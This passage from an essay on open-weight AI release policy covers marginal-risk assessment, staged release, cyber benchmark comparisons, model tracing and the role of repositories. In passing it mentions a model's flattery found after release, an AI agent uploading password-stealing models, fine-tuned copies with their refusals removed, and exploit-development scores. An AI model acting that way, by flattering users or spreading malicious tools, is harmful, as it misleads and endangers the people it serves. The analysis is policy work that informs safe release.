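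A reader of a model card has much less information than OpenAI had. If the card contains twenty tests and well-made charts, the reader may assume that the developer checked everything important. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual methods for testing a model's defences can make those defences seem more durable than they are. A polished card can also be forged, as with the fake Privacy Filter.

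These cases show that false confidence is possible, but not how common it is. Researchers could find out by giving buyers model cards of different quality for the same models and checking who chooses better. In the meantime, developers can reduce the danger with little effort by listing what they did not test, as OpenAI did for its child-safety classifier.

### The case for open weights

Public weights also let honest people repair a model, which transparency alone does not. A hospital that finds a fault in a closed model can complain or cancel its subscription, but if it has a model's weights, it can repair its own copy without having to persuade the developer that the fault matters.

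Public weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, as they did with Reflection 70B, and do safety research that requires access to a model's internals. Closed developers sometimes give researchers special access, but they choose who gets it. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting this access than those who study defence.

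Defenders have already benefited from open models. Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help. Axios reports that Z.ai's models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, some of them in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offers to scan the code of open-source projects. These discoveries protect people only once someone fixes the flaws, but a volunteer project could hardly have paid experts to search so thoroughly. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American military research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws.

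Open models are often cheaper too. In UK AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the lowest price, a small security team could afford to test its own network every day, but a criminal could also afford daily attacks. Users can also adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. And because a company can't recall released weights, it can't withdraw a model that a clinic depends on.

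The last argument is that if only a few companies have the best models, they decide what everyone else may do with them. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions whether that is acceptable. He also doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people, since such models are already available elsewhere. Thinking Machines argues that every model contains its makers' assumptions, and that open weights let other people examine and revise those assumptions. This is a good point, though the company runs a fine-tuning service and so benefits when people want to adapt models.

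None of this means that every model should be open. Casper and colleagues think that releasing some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. We can't tell which models fall into each group from a general argument for or against openness.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. If a criminal can already find a piece of information with a search engine, a model that repeats it adds little risk.

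*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of the test. For a model that might help criminals attack hospitals, for example, an analyst first specifies who the attackers are and how they would use the model. The analyst then estimates the risk of such attacks without open models and examines the defences that hospitals already have. The last three steps are to look for evidence that the model would add to the risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions and doubts behind the answer.

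The framework helps show where people disagree. Someone who thinks the model is dangerous may be imagining a novice using it, while someone who thinks it is harmless may be imagining an expert who doesn't need it. But the framework can't make up for missing evidence. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk for uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

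Developers have since begun to collect such evidence. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested the model itself and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned copies of the model to comply with harmful requests. These copies were no more helpful with weapons or hacking than existing open models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, because people could already download models at least as strong. Such tests provide better evidence than a refusal rate, although the company made the final judgement about its own product.

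The verdict can depend heavily on which test the developer chooses. Z.ai published these results for GLM-5.3 in August 2026:

| Model | Weights | CyberGym (finding known flaws) | ExploitBench (developing attacks that use flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6 | 76.5 |

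GLM-5.3 scored only slightly higher than Kimi K3 on CyberGym but 22 points higher on ExploitBench. ExploitBench is closer to what an attacker needs, so looking only at CyberGym could understate what the release added.

An open model can add more risk than a closed model with stronger skills, because the closed model's developer can watch for misuse and block customers. GLM-5.3 may therefore have added risk even though it was well behind two closed models on ExploitBench.

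Each release also raises the baseline for the next, so the small increases that concerned Wallace and colleagues can each pass the test. If developers accept any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and every new model adds exactly 5%, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and 165% higher after twenty. A simple remedy is to compare each model with those available on a fixed date as well as with its latest rival. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend regularly reviewing whether the accumulated change calls for a stricter standard.

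The baseline can also move in the other direction. If hospitals repair their systems, a model that would have been dangerous in January may be acceptable in June. Developers who use this argument should be able to show that hospitals have made the repairs.

### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives developers time to learn about a model while they can still withdraw it. A developer might first give access to a few security teams, then let the public use the model on the developer's servers, and publish the weights last. Thinking Machines would give defenders early access so that they can repair systems, let vetted groups fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and let safety researchers examine its internals. Monitoring public use would then show how people use the model.

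The GPT-4o episode is decent evidence for testing a model in public before releasing its weights. OpenAI's tests missed the model's flattery, but two days of wide use exposed it. A developer that offered a model to the public on its own servers for a month before publishing the weights would have a fair chance of finding such faults while it could still fix every copy. Misuse is harder to detect this way, because a patient attacker can wait for the weights.

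Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking skills. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public. In early September, Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads over the previous month and listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Many of those downloads were probably repeated or automatic, but the weights could no longer be recalled.

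A two-week delay is better than none, but many organisations take longer than that to install an urgent update. The model card omits what the partners found and what Z.ai changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made anyone safer. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present the release as an example of good practice. It would be a better example if the company published how many flaws defenders fixed during the delay.

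Developers also have no agreed rule for moving from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines lists this among its unanswered questions, along with how to measure whether defenders are ready. One developer's caution may also achieve little because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, another company can freely publish a model that the first would consider too dangerous. They propose a common system in which developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Without such a system, staged release mainly delays the risks, and the length of the delay depends on how soon someone else releases a similar model.

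Some researchers have tried to develop options between closed and fully open release. A developer can give users most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody can run the model without the developer. Casper and colleagues report that this makes the model slower, and that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Another method encrypts the model so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it, but current systems handle only tens of millions of weights, while the leading open models have around a trillion.

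### Tracing a model's origins

If someone finds a fault in an open model, tracing the model can help identify the products that contain it. To make a model traceable, a developer can hide a watermark in its weights, such as a faint numerical pattern, or train it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Researchers can also compare two models' weights statistically to find out whether one came from the other, even without the developer's cooperation.

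This last method could help the federal contractor who suspects that a supplier has renamed a Chinese model. Comparing two models takes little compute, and the contractor would need to check only a few dozen popular base models. Mapping all of Hugging Face is much harder. According to Casper and colleagues, it would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may be uploaded in a day. Existing methods also work less well on models merged from several parents, or trained on another model's answers without copying its weights.

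Watermarks are less dependable because fine-tuning, compression and merging, which honest users also do, can make current ones undetectable. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model is unrelated to the original, and a false match could lead to an unfair accusation. Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat tracing with some effort, but think tracing still makes anonymous misuse harder.

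Tracing also requires access to the model. An investigator can check a public upload, or a product whose maker hands over the weights, but not a copy on a criminal's computer. Tracing is probably most useful for informing honest people, such as a company that doesn't know its fifth-generation model descends from a faulty one.

### What repositories can do

After release, the repository hosting a model often has more practical power to prevent harm than the developer. It can put a warning on the model's page, require users to identify themselves, or remove the model. Because downloads are concentrated in relatively few models, warnings on a few dozen of the most downloaded ones could reach many users.

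Repositories can act quickly against a clear violation, as Hugging Face did with the password-stealing models that an AI agent uploaded. Finding violations is harder, and Casper and colleagues note that sites hosting huge numbers of models can struggle to identify and remove the ones that break their rules. Tse and colleagues add that the original model's use restrictions may disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

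According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Better documentation of the original models would not have stopped the people who made it. Removing the modified versions from large sites makes them harder to find, and there is no good argument for hosting a model made to produce such material. Text models with their refusals removed are a harder case because safety researchers use them too. A repository could require users to identify themselves before downloading these models instead of deleting them, which would deter some casual misuse and still let researchers work.

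Repositories could also do more to spread corrections. If users had to log in to download a model, the site could email everyone who had downloaded a faulty version and link to the new one. It could do the same for anyone who had uploaded a derivative and named the parent model. This would be the closest an open model could come to a product recall, but it would miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere, and nobody would have to install the replacement.
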